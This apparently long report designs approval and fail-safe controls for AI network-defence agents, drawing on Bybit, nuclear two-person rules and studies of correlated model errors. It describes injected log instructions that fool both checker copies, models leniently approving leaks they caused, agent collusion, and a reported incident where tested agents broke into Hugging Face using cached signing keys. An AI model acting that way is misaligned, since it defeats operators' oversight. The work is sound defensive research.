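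A multisignature is probably the better choice for two officers and a few gateways, because the gateways' own records then show who approved the cutoff. A threshold signature suits equipment that can check only one signature, and the organization can replace an officer without changing the key the equipment uses to verify signatures. However, a threshold signature needs a separate record of who took part.

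Current agent software mostly resembles the last row. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examines ten software packages for running agents and concludes that none produces an approval record an outsider could verify. The packages generally store approvals as unsigned flags. An action could change between approval and execution in four of the eight approval mechanisms where this test applied.

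### Approving one cutoff

Kodathala and colleagues set two conditions for an approval to protect anything. Someone who has taken over the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs. European payment rules already include the second condition. The code a customer enters for a remote payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, and changing either makes the code invalid.

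An approval for the base-wide cutoff could meet both conditions in six steps:

1. The agent prepares an exact request: disable the outside links on both gateways, and leave the reconnection channel open.
2. An approval service that the agent cannot alter writes this into a fixed record. The record names the targets, the facts about the network that the decision relies on, an expiry time and a serial number.
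3. The service computes the record's digest, a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the record changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two records with the same one.
4. Two officers read the record on separate devices. Each device computes the digest for itself, and each officer signs it.
5. The controller that commands the gateways verifies the signatures, the expiry time and the serial number. It then checks that the facts in the record are still true.
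6. The controller carries out the stored record once, marks the serial number as used, and saves a receipt of what it did.

In the UT Austin lecture's example, an approval expires after 15 minutes. If the facts have changed, the system should stop and prepare a new request instead of adapting the old approval. The receipt should record both the predicted and the observed effects, because an agent's own account is not evidence of what happened.

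Deciding which facts to include in the record is harder than signing them. A network under attack changes constantly, so an approval tied to its complete state would be invalid before the second officer had read it. An approval tied to no facts could still be used after the attack had ended. The record should contain only facts that would change the officers' decision, such as whether the reconnection channel works and whether aircraft depend on the link.

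If all six steps work, the signatures prove that the required keys signed this action, but not that the officers understood it, that nobody forced them, or that what they read was true. Kodathala and colleagues make a similar distinction for their own system, in which a user signs with a phone. Anyone with the user's public key can verify that the phone signed a particular digest, but not that the user saw the corresponding action. The user relies on a page to display the action accurately, because the part of the phone that signs does not show what it is signing.

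### The Bybit theft

Bybit, the exchange that lost the $1.5 billion, kept some of its ether in a "cold" wallet, designed to keep its keys off the internet. This multisignature wallet required three signatures, and staff operated it through a web application called Safe{Wallet}. On February 21, 2025, they began a routine transfer to a "hot" wallet, which is connected to the internet. Bybit (2025) announced the same day that an attacker had "masked the signing interface" and taken control of the cold wallet. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea.

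Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last to sign. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* summarizes the account he gave in a livestream about two hours later. The signing page had a genuine web address and showed all the signers the correct destination, but the data changed on its way to the Ledger, the small device that held his key. Zhou said he had not verified the transaction on the Ledger's own screen before he signed.

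Checking the device might not have been enough. American Banker quotes Zhou's complaint about transfers from such wallets: "it doesn't exactly show the destination; it shows a lot of code." He learned of the theft when his chief financial officer called, 30 minutes after he had logged on to approve the transfer, according to The Star's *A US$1.5bil hack* (2025).

The attackers had reached the signing page through its supplier, Safe, which confirmed that they had compromised a developer's computer (The Block, *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*). Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, found that the altered program substituted a different transaction at the moment of signing and then restored the original data. They infer that each signer saw the intended transfer on the page. The transaction that the three people actually signed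 gave the attackers control of the wallet.

The cryptography worked as intended. Nobody forged a signature or stole a key, and the wallet verified three valid signatures on the transaction it executed. The three keys were separate, but the signers all relied on the same web application to show them what they were signing. A fourth signer using the same page would probably have signed too. Several crews at Minot had likewise relied on one mistaken belief about what the missiles carried.

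Displays therefore need to be as independent as keys. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends checking each transaction with a separate program on a separate, secure workstation, then comparing its digest with the one on the signing device. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that tests transactions against fixed policies. They also think Bybit should have used a simpler wallet that could only make transfers, which would have made the details easier to read. Bybit had previously approved a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type, so even a careful signer might not have been suspicious.

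Bybit may have had a chance to add another check. CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* cites reporting that the exchange kept using Safe's software even though it knew the software was incompatible with another of its security services.

For the base-wide cutoff, the two officers' devices should receive the record by different routes and display it with software from different suppliers. At least one officer should also get information about the attack that does not pass through the agent, such as readings from a separate sensor.

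### Does an independent display help?

Kodathala and colleagues tested this with a system they call ASU, in which a gateway outside the agent builds the display directly from the action. The agent can add an explanation, which appears in a box marked as untrusted. In one test, a user had asked the agent to email a report to a manager. The agent's request also included a hidden copy to an outsider, which its explanation didn't mention. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All 15 approved the request when they saw only the agent's explanation and refused it when they saw the gateway's display.

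Across the whole set of tests, the gateway's display raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. In a separate test with a simulated approver that compared the display with the task, attacks based on a false description succeeded 3% of the time, down from 54%. No people took part in these tests, so the results do not show how often an officer would notice a discrepancy.

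Moving the approval to a second device produced no measurable gain over a display on the agent's own computer, but the comparison assumed that this display was trustworthy. Giving the officers separate devices is useful when that assumption fails, but adds little if all the devices load the same corrupted page, as happened at Bybit.

ASU also could not prevent every bad approval. When the agent sent many requests in a row, the simulated approver eventually approved a bad one in 45% to 60% of trials, which is early evidence that approver fatigue is a problem.

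### Threshold approval for AI agents

ASU has been tested more than the other recent designs, but it requires only one approver. Proposals that require several approvers for an agent's actions have less supporting evidence.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes that several supervisors approve dangerous actions by robots controlled by a language model. If each supervisor signs separately, the work of checking signatures grows in proportion to the number of approvers. A threshold signature would be more compact but harder to set up. According to the paper, the wait for supervisors to respond will probably matter more than the computing time, and it could be measured with a small user study or a scripted approval service. Supervisors could approve a class of low-risk actions in advance for one mission, but approval for a high-risk action would apply only to one robot, one version of the mission and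 a limited time.

*HDP* (2026) describes a protocol for recording which human authorized an agent's work. A planned version would let a set number of people authorize an agent together by threshold signature, but in the current version, several people can authorize an agent only one after another. The protocol records what they authorized but doesn't enforce it, so something else would have to stop an agent that exceeded its authorization.

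*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a 2-of-3 rule for releasing payments when an AI assistant acts for a customer. The possible signers are the customer, the assistant and an underwriter who insures the deal. The assistant must sign, along with either of the other two, so the assistant and the underwriter can release a payment without the customer. A rule like this would be a poor fit for the base-wide cutoff because it gives the agent a veto and counts the agent as one of its own approvers.

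### How many signers?

Shamir saw that a single copy of a key in a safe is hard to steal but easy to lose, and that each extra copy makes loss less likely but theft more likely. A threshold scheme, which splits the key into *n* shares and requires any *k* of them to sign, can reduce both risks. He recommended *n* = 2*k* − 1, as in 2-of-3 or 3-of-5. The group can then lose *k* − 1 shares and still sign, while a thief needs at least *k* shares.

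In the table below, each officer has a 90% chance of being reachable in time, and a thief has a 1% chance of getting any given officer's key. Both rates are invented, and each officer's chances are independent of the others'.

| Rule | Enough officers are reachable | A thief gets enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 1 in 100 |
| 2 of 2 | 81% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 1 in 3,400 |
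| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 1 in 100,000 |

The 2-of-2 rule copies a two-person crew most closely and is the least available of the five rules. It suits a launch center, where two officers are always on duty together, better than a network whose approvers may be asleep or traveling. The 3-of-5 rule does better than 2-of-3 on both measures, but it requires five trained officers and takes the time of three of them in an emergency.

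These figures understate the risks of every rule that involves more than one officer, because real failures are often shared. A single attack could make all five officers unreachable if their phones use the base's network. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single corrupted display deceives everyone, the risk of a wrongful cutoff under the 3-of-5 rule rises from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

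*k* and *n* also determine how many people it takes to block an action. Under a 2-of-3 rule, two officers can prevent the cutoff by refusing. When *k* equals *n*, everyone has a veto, as in the proposal for computer chips that start a large training run only after all parties have signed. Shamir warned that such vetoes can paralyze a group.

If one officer loses a key, a 2-of-3 rule works like 2-of-2, and the chance of reaching enough officers in the example falls from 97.2% to 81%. Shamir's method lets the group replace its shares without changing the secret, by choosing a new curve that has the same value at zero. A thief cannot combine an old share with a new one to recover the secret, but two old shares would still recover it, so the officers must destroy the shares they replace.

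The cutoff may also block an order to reconnect, so at least *k* of the signers should be on the base or have a link to it that the cutoff leaves open.

### Emergency override

Eventually, too few signers will be available during a real attack. According to the UT Austin lecture, a system should never treat an absent operator as having given permission. A blocked agent should instead report why it stopped, what it observed and what it would do next, so the first person to arrive can decide quickly.

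An organization can also build in an override by giving people unequal shares, as Shamir describes. If signing a check takes three shares, a company can give its president three, each vice-president two and each executive one. The president can then sign alone, while a vice-president needs one other person. A base could give its commander enough shares to order the cutoff alone.

The drawback is that a thief will look for the commander's shares. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of stealing them, the chance of an unauthorized cutoff is at least 1 in 100, however many signatures everyone else needs. A narrower override would be safer. For example, one officer could cut the links for ten minutes to slow an intruder while someone finds a second officer, but a longer cutoff would need two signatures. Even a ten-minute cutoff could do damage if aircraft depended on the links.

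An override also needs an auditor who cannot use it and does not report to anyone who can. Each use should immediately alert the other signers and be recorded on a computer that the person using the override cannot alter. The auditor should count uses as well as review them, because frequent overrides suggest that *k* is too high or that too few officers are on call. Changes to the list of accepted keys need the same scrutiny, since anyone who can add two keys to that list can approve a cutoff without an override.

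## Can two copies of one AI model satisfy the two-person rule?

Two copies of one AI model are a poor substitute for two officers under the two-person rule. An organization that requires two signatures for a base-wide cutoff may not have two officers available at night, so it could give the keys to software. One copy of the model would propose the cutoff and sign for it, and a second copy would review the proposal and add the other signature. The gateways would receive two valid signatures, just as they would from two officers. The second copy can catch the first one's random slips, but it tends to have the same blind spots and is no more trustworthy than the first.

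### What the rule requires

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) calls the rule the two-person concept. The concept's stated purpose was to ensure that nobody working alone could carry out a wrong or unauthorized act on a nuclear weapon, its delivery system or a critical component. The Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), which replaced the 2013 document, aims only to "minimize and detect" the opportunities for such an act. The newer wording is closer to the Defense Department's definition of "prevent", which gives no absolute assurance.

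Under both instructions, a team consists of at least two people, each of whom must:

- hold certification under a personnel reliability program;
- know the surety requirements of the task;
- be able to detect an incorrect act promptly;
- have completed surety training;
- have an assignment to perform the task.

Each team member must also take immediate steps to prevent or stop a wrong act and must report it. This duty lasts until they have secured the weapon or authorized people have relieved them. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person in a "no-lone zone" has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person touches nothing. A team member may go out of sight briefly if they could do nothing harmful there. For example, one member of a three-person team may use a lavatory inside the zone. A real emergency can justify deviating from the rule, but a war exercise cannot.

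The U.S. Air Force also forbids some pairings. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team. The guards who control entry to a no-lone zone also work under the two-person concept, but they may not team with anyone inside. A visitor who does not qualify may enter to do a specific job, but only with a full two-person team as escort, and the escorts must be able to recognize a wrong act.

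People with access to Sigma 14 information also may not join a two-person team that could reach a weapon, however trustworthy they are. Sigma 14 is the Department of Defense's label for sensitive information about how someone could deliberately cause an unauthorized nuclear detonation, including ways to bypass a weapon's protections. The instruction does not explain why these people are excluded, but the likely reason is to separate those who know how to defeat the controls from those who have a chance to try.

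Two-person integrity, a related rule for cryptographic keys, requires at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone handles certain highly sensitive keys. Someone with access to a key alone could secretly copy it and use it later somewhere else. The two-person concept instead guards against wrong acts on a weapon. The base-wide cutoff needs both kinds of protection, the first for its signing keys and the second for the decision to sign. Two model copies on the same server could easily fail to protect the keys, because an administrator who can read the server's memory could take both.

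### Screening people and models

Officials use personnel reliability screening to decide who may join a team. The Mobility Forum's *Safe, Secure, and Reliable* quotes an Air Force manual that describes the parts of this process as screening, security investigation and continuous evaluation, all meant to reduce the danger from insiders. Supervisors must pass relevant information to the officials who certify people. Inside Defense reports that an April 2024 version of the manual sets out how to "select and maintain" reliable individuals. Evaluation has to continue after certification because an officer who was reliable last year may since have become ill or gone into debt.

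The nearest equivalent for an AI model is testing before deployment and monitoring afterward. A model is in some ways easier to screen than a person. Testers can put it through thousands of staged temptations, and its weights stay the same until the developer changes them.

The two-person rule assumes that officials have screened two individuals, but testing one copy of a model also tests the other. Suppose one in 10,000 officers who pass screening would misuse a weapon. If officers are paired at random and act independently, both officers would be willing to misuse it in one pair in 100 million. If one in 10,000 models that pass screening has the same flaw, both copies have it, so the chance of a bad pair is still one in 10,000. The figure for officers is optimistic because people can recruit one another or share a motive, as the cheating at Malmstrom showed, but a dishonest officer still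 has to find a willing partner.

When the developer releases a new version, both copies are new on the same day. The rule against pairing two interim-certified people suggests that a new model should at first work with a person or with a model that has a longer record.

### Two copies as a crew

The table compares two copies of one model with the requirements for a crew.

| Requirement | Do two copies meet it? | Reason |
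|---|---|---|
| Both certified as reliable | Only as one individual | A flaw that the tests missed is in both copies |
| Both trained and assigned to the task | Probably | Both can receive the same rules and a map of the network |
| Each can promptly detect a wrong act | Partly | The second copy may miss what the first missed |
| Each acts to stop a wrong act | Yes, with suitable software | The gateways can wait for the second approval |
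| Not both interim-certified | Not at first | A new version has no record in either copy |
| Entry controller stays separate | Yes, if designers assign the roles that way | Other software can decide what data reaches the agent |
| No knowledge of bypasses | Doubtful | Both copies know whatever the model learned in training |

Software can meet the duty to stop a wrong act better than people can. A human partner has to notice the act and step in quickly enough. If the controller that commands the gateways does nothing until the second approval arrives, the first copy can never act alone. A second copy that only logs a warning while the first can already act would not meet the requirement.

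The separation between entry controllers and the people inside is also useful in software. If an organization uses the same copy of a model to screen incoming logs for hostile instructions and to approve the agent's actions, text that deceives the copy at the first check may well deceive it again at the second, so the organization has fewer safeguards than it thinks.

Bypass knowledge is harder to control. Models learn from large amounts of public text, including writing on computer security, and some policy gates return the exact test an agent failed. If a developer trains the model on records of such refusals, every copy may learn where the gate is weak. But an operator can erase a copy's context, which is an advantage over using an officer, who can't be made to forget a briefing. A copy that spent the day looking for holes in the gate can start the next day knowing nothing about them,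 provided nobody has trained the model on the results.

### What a second checker adds

The more often a second checker catches bad actions that the first missed, the more protection it adds. If the first checker misses a share *p* of bad actions, and the second misses a share *q* of those, both miss a share *p* × *q* of all bad actions. In the table, the first checker misses 1% of bad actions, and all percentages are hypothetical.

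| Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Bad actions that both miss | Improvement over one checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as with independent checkers of equal skill | 1 in 10,000 | 99% fewer misses |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 90% fewer |
| 60% | 6 in 1,000 | 40% fewer |
| 100% | 10 in 1,000 | None |

The 60% row could arise if, out of every 1,000 bad actions, the model always misses six because of an error it learned in training, and misses four others by chance because its output is partly random. A second copy would catch nearly all of the four, but no number of copies would catch the six. Sagan warned of this kind of common-cause failure when he wrote about adding guards.

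A second approver also affects the "always" side of the always/never rule, because it may refuse a cutoff that the base needs. If each of two independent checkers wrongly refuses 2% of necessary cutoffs, together they block about 4%. If they refuse exactly the same ones, they block only 2%. Similar checkers therefore block fewer necessary cutoffs, but they also give less protection.

Average miss rates understate the danger from a deliberate attack. An intruder with access to the same model can privately test different wordings until one works reliably, then plant it in a log. If both copies on the base read that log, the second is likely to fail whenever the first does, even if the two rarely make the same mistake in ordinary use.

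### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. Engineers were already using two versions on the Airbus A310, where separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they continued to disagree. Swedish railway signals turned red when two programs gave different results. Such comparisons can catch an error in one program but not an error that both make.

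In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from one specification. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran every version on a million more tests and compared its answers with those of a program they had checked much more thoroughly.

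The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures at the same rates would have produced only about 126. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some students had made the same mistake without any contact. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Others considered only one of the two ways an angle can show that three points lie on a straight line. About half the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from one university shared failures with programs from the other. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest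 that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

The experiment was controversial, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some supporters of N-version programming had described their work inaccurately. They had concluded only that several versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that they were useless, and their result applied to one small program. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), later work by Hatton found that multiple versions could still bring useful gains even if they were not independent.

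The students had different educations, yet they made many of the same mistakes. Two copies of a model have identical training, so their errors are probably at least as similar.

### Language models share mistakes too

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines shared mistakes among hundreds of models. In one data set, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another data set, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

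This 60% measures something different from the 60% in the table of misses. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, while the table's figure is how often the second checker is wrong when the first is. An approver can only approve or refuse, so two approvers who are both wrong about an action always agree. The study is good evidence that models go wrong for shared reasons, but it does not give a miss rate for a pair of approvers.

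Error consistency is a more suitable measure for approvers. It is 0 if two models fail together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always fail together. If two checkers each miss a share *p* of bad actions and their error consistency on those actions is *k*, the share they both miss is *p*² + *kp*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 1%, both checkers miss 1 in 10,000 bad actions when *k* is 0, and about 60 in 10,000 when *k* is 0.6. An organization could measure *k* for its own checkers instead of guessing it.

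*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this measure to account for which wrong answers models choose and how confident they are. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more errors in common. If this trend has continued, replacing both checkers with better models would reduce the number of mistakes each makes but increase the proportion they share. But both studies used models from before mid-2025, and neither tested agents that approve actions.

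Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 others had answered questions correctly. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. For example, the large Qwen2.5 judge marked a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a more capable Llama model 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will mark that mistake as correct. The experiment does not prove that similarity causes the favoritism, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities. Checking an action may also be easier than answering an exam question, which could make shared errors less serious.

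Two studies from 2026 address the question about copies more directly. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* resembles Knight and Leveson's experiment, with 12 models writing programs for 224 problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have given, and groups of five achieved 44%. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, the figure fell below 30%. Extra versions from the same model therefore improved reliability, and versions from different models improved it more, but both fell far short of the gain expected from independent failures. These percentages may not apply to approving actions, which is a different task from writing programs.

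In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is a reason to let any single approver block an action instead of taking a majority vote. However, with 15 approvers, at least one would probably also object to many harmless actions. A lone correct answer on a multiple-choice test may also be a lucky guess.

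Nearly all models appear to share some mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same wrong answer out of nine. A faulty answer key could explain some of these cases, but using any two of those models as approvers would not have protected against the rest.

### When a model reviews its own work

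An even simpler arrangement is to have the agent check its own action before executing it, without a second copy. Several earlier studies found that models prefer their own output. One from 2024 found that GPT-4 could recognize text it had written and linked this ability to a preference for that text. Another, from 2025, found that the preference extended to the output of other models in the same family. The preference may be harmless when a strong model's answers really are better, so it does not by itself show that a model is a bad reviewer.

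*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) avoided this difficulty by keeping the action the same and changing only how it was presented. In one condition, the model rated an action that a user had pasted into a new conversation. In another, it rated the same action after it had appeared as the model's own output earlier in the conversation. The study tested ten models from three families on tasks including code review and handling email.

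Models generally judged actions more leniently when those actions appeared in their own part of the conversation. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve code that had followed a planted malicious instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the documents itself. Just telling a model that it had written the action had little effect, and letting it reason more did not reliably help. The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, so tests that use prepared examples can understate the risk of self-review.

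These results count against self-review but support using a second copy with a fresh context. When a model rated its own software patches in a new conversation, it scored a working patch above a failing one about 99% of the time, compared with 89% when it rated them in the same response in which it wrote them. A fresh copy can evidently recognize many of its own model's failures. But these were mostly ordinary coding errors, and a log entry that an intruder wrote to deceive the model would be a harder test.

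### Choosing the second checker

A copy's main strengths are that it is always available and never tires. It can review the five-hundredth isolation request of the day as carefully as the first, as long as the harness starts a new context for each review. It should catch slips such as a mistyped machine number or a step that the first copy skipped by chance. If the alternative is no review, a second copy is probably worth using.

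An organization can make the copies less alike by giving them different prompts. It could tell the second copy to look for reasons to refuse, and show it the exact action and the original evidence but not the first copy's explanation. This reduces the influence of the first copy's reasoning but does not change what the model knows. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the software development environment would do little to reduce shared faults. Different prompts for the same model are probably also a minor difference.

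Models from different developers should differ more, as the 2026 study of code suggests, but the developer's name is an imperfect guide. Among the 71 models, pairs from the same company agreed on their errors only about two percentage points more often than other pairs, after Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the models. A buyer should therefore compare the models' mistakes and ask the suppliers whether the models share a base model.

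A rule-based checker, ordinary software with fixed conditions, fails for different reasons than a language model does. A planted sentence cannot make it treat a gateway as a laptop. It can check that one gateway still works before it allows the agent to isolate the other, every time and in milliseconds. But it enforces only the conditions its designers thought of, and an error in the inventory would affect both it and the model. None of the studies described here measured how often a rule-based checker and a language model miss the same bad actions, so the argument for combining them is based on how they work.

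Of these checkers, the nuclear rule was written only for the human. Officials can screen a person separately from the model, and a person may know something that is in neither the logs nor the inventory, such as that aircraft are due to land. But people are slow and get tired, and an officer who reads only the agent's explanation adds little independent judgment. Human errors are also not necessarily independent of a model's. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research in which image-recognition models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

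| Second checker | Most useful against | What it may share with the agent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh context and different prompt | Random slips, leniency toward its own work | Everything the model learned in training | Extra copies do not remove shared blind spots |
| Model from another developer | Some errors peculiar to one model | Training data, common misconceptions | Needs a second supplier and testing of the pair |
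| Rule-based checker | Known dangerous actions, persuasive text | Inventory and other input data | Misses what its designers did not foresee |
| Person | Unusual circumstances, errors of purpose | The display and the agent's explanation | Slow, and may tire or defer to the agent |

A fairly small test can reveal whether two checkers are too alike. Testers could give both the same 1,000 bad actions. If each misses 1% and their errors are independent, they will probably share no misses. If the second misses 60% of what the first misses, they will share about six, which would be strong evidence of a common weakness.

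Finding no shared misses proves much less than finding some. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 bad actions get past both checkers, testers would need to try about 30,000 bad actions without a shared miss. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. Ordinary test cases may also omit the attack that matters. And if two models colluded, as some AI agents did during a test in July 2026, figures for accidental errors would no longer apply.

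A fresh copy plus a rule-based checker is reasonable for isolating an ordinary laptop, because someone can reconnect it. The base-wide cutoff needs two approvers who could each have qualified separately. The Air Force's provision for visitors offers a way to include the agent without making it an approver. The agent could prepare the cutoff and carry it out while escorted by two people who can recognize and stop a wrong act, just as an uncertified technician can work on a weapon without counting as a member of the crew.

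## Can an AI agent be made to fail safe?

An AI agent can be made to fail safe in tasks it can stop at any moment without making things worse, such as reading logs. Defending a network often isn't such a task. Nuclear weapons have codes, approvers and paired crews to guard against human error and misuse, but they must also stay safe in fires, crashes and lightning strikes, when nobody may be able to intervene. Their designers include parts that leave the weapon inert however the accident unfolds. Software can copy much of this design, but an agent in the middle of a task may have no inert state.

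### How a warhead fails safe

*A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) recounts that early designers assumed, without testing, that in an accident soldered joints would open and short circuits would turn a weapon into a dud. Tests later showed that damaged parts behaved unpredictably and could pass electricity toward the firing circuits. Accidents like the one at Goldsboro also showed that a bomb falling from a broken aircraft goes through much the same motions as one dropped on purpose. The weapon therefore had to require separate evidence that a person intended it to detonate.

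The resulting design, called enhanced nuclear detonation safety, follows four principles:

- Isolation: a barrier surrounds the parts essential to detonation and keeps out electrical energy, such as lightning or a power surge.
- Incompatibility: a gateway in the barrier, called a stronglink, opens only to a unique signal, a pattern of pulses that nature is extremely unlikely to produce.
- Inoperability: a weaklink, which is a part the weapon needs in order to detonate, fails under less heat or force than the stronglink and the barrier can withstand.
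- Independence: a weapon typically has two stronglinks with different patterns, so a flaw that opens one should not open the other.

In a fire, the barrier and the closed stronglinks at first keep stray current away from the critical parts. As the heat rises, the weaklink fails permanently. The barrier may melt later, but by then the weapon cannot detonate. Donnell calls this "assured safety", and it does not require engineers to predict the details of the accident.

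*The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1992) compares the signal to a route through a maze. Each step offers two directions, there is no going back, and one wrong turn locks the stronglink in its safe condition. If the pulses were random, a maze of 20 steps would stop all but about one attempt in a million (2^20 ≈ 1,050,000). But damaged equipment does not behave randomly. It may repeat the same pulse, so engineers choose patterns that such regular behavior is unlikely to match.

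One stronglink responds to human intent and the other to the weapon's flight. The weapon often stores the flight pattern and releases it when sensors detect the expected trajectory. But according to the Department of Defense, the weapon cannot store the human-intent signal, and a person must enter it. Spray and Cooper apply the same principle to the aircraft's controls and recommend keeping the intent pattern on a separate object, such as a plug-in key or a card, until the crew wants to use the weapon. If the equipment does not contain the pattern, a fire cannot release it, and engineers do not have to prove that every wire between the crew and the weapon is safe.

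These precautions guard against accidents and what Spray and Cooper call the "friendly fiddler", not against a determined adversary. An agent is harder to guard against than a fire because it can search for the signal it needs.

### The four principles in software

The closest software equivalent of isolation is network separation, in which the agent's computer has no route to the switches and gateways except through the policy gate. A one-way link is stricter. Its hardware carries data in only one direction, so a network agent that receives logs over it cannot send a command back. That suits an agent that only reads logs, but an agent that isolates machines needs a path for its commands. The link also lets in any hostile instruction that an intruder has planted in the logs. Donnell notes that every barrier leaks a little, so weapon designers work out how much energy the critical parts can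 tolerate. Nobody can set a similar limit for text, since a single sentence may mislead an agent.

The counterpart to incompatibility is an approval token that the agent can neither generate nor reach. Unlike a unique signal, the token has to be secret and different each time. The rule against storing human intent applies almost unchanged. A signing key in the harness's settings breaks it, and so does a saved "always allow" choice. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident, in which agents under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, shows the danger of stored keys. Agents running on a different model found signing-key material that earlier activity had left in a cache and used it to create new administrator credentials. If the key exists only on an officer's own device, the harness cannot forge an approval, although it can still block or misdescribe one.

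An AI agent's closest equivalent to a weaklink is a lease, a credential that expires unless something renews it. It expires without a stop command, which helps if an intruder has cut the operators' connection. Weapon designers ideally put weaklinks next to stronglinks so that both are exposed to the same heat. Similarly, renewal should depend on whatever makes the agent safe to run, such as its monitor and log recorder, so that the agent loses its authority if either fails. Unlike a weaklink, which relies on physical properties such as a melting point, a lease works only if the switches enforce it.

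To be independent, the two gates need to be built differently. *GURU* (2026), a design for supervising AI agents in critical operations, cites the nuclear industry's experience with digital control equipment, where using different designs is the established defense against software faults that identical copies share. But Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that different code may not be enough. The two stronglinks are a better pattern to copy because they respond to different kinds of evidence. For the base-wide cutoff, one gate could verify the officers' signatures while the other used its own sensor to confirm that the reconnection channel works.

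### How much a lease allows

A short lease can still allow many actions. Suppose the network agent takes ten actions a second and its credential lasts five minutes. If the agent becomes untrustworthy just after a renewal, it can take another 3,000 actions (10 per second × 300 seconds) before the credential expires, even if the renewal service detects the problem at once. Shorter leases reduce this number but require more renewals.

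| Length of lease | Most actions after trust is lost | Renewals per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 288 |
| 1 minute | 600 | 1,440 |
| 10 seconds | 100 | 8,640 |
| 1 second | 10 | 86,400 |

With a ten-second lease, the agent loses its credential whenever the renewal service fails for more than ten seconds. An intruder could cause such a failure to disarm the agent defending the network, a software form of denying authorized use. A one-minute lease would survive brief failures but allow six times as many bad actions.

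The table assumes that the service notices the problem immediately. If the service takes an hour, the agent can take 36,000 actions before the lease has any effect. A service that renews the credential of every agent that responds checks only that the agent is running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents regained internet access on July 8 and that a security alert prompted the main investigation on July 19. A lease renewed throughout those 11 days would not have stopped them. A lease therefore works best with a limit on the number of actions, such as the budget of five isolations an hour.

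### Disabling an agent that has spread

Revoking an agent's keys and stopping its processes is much like activating a warhead's command disablement system. Active protection, by contrast, needs no human decision. Its software counterpart would destroy the agent's credentials when it detected tampering, for example with the agent's logs. That would be faster than waiting for an operator, but a false alarm would leave the network without its defender, and an intruder might trigger one deliberately.

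Revoking a token may not take effect immediately, because a switch that checks tokens without contacting the service that issued them will accept a revoked token until it expires. Stopping the agent's main process may also leave behind scripts, scheduled jobs and accounts that the agent created.

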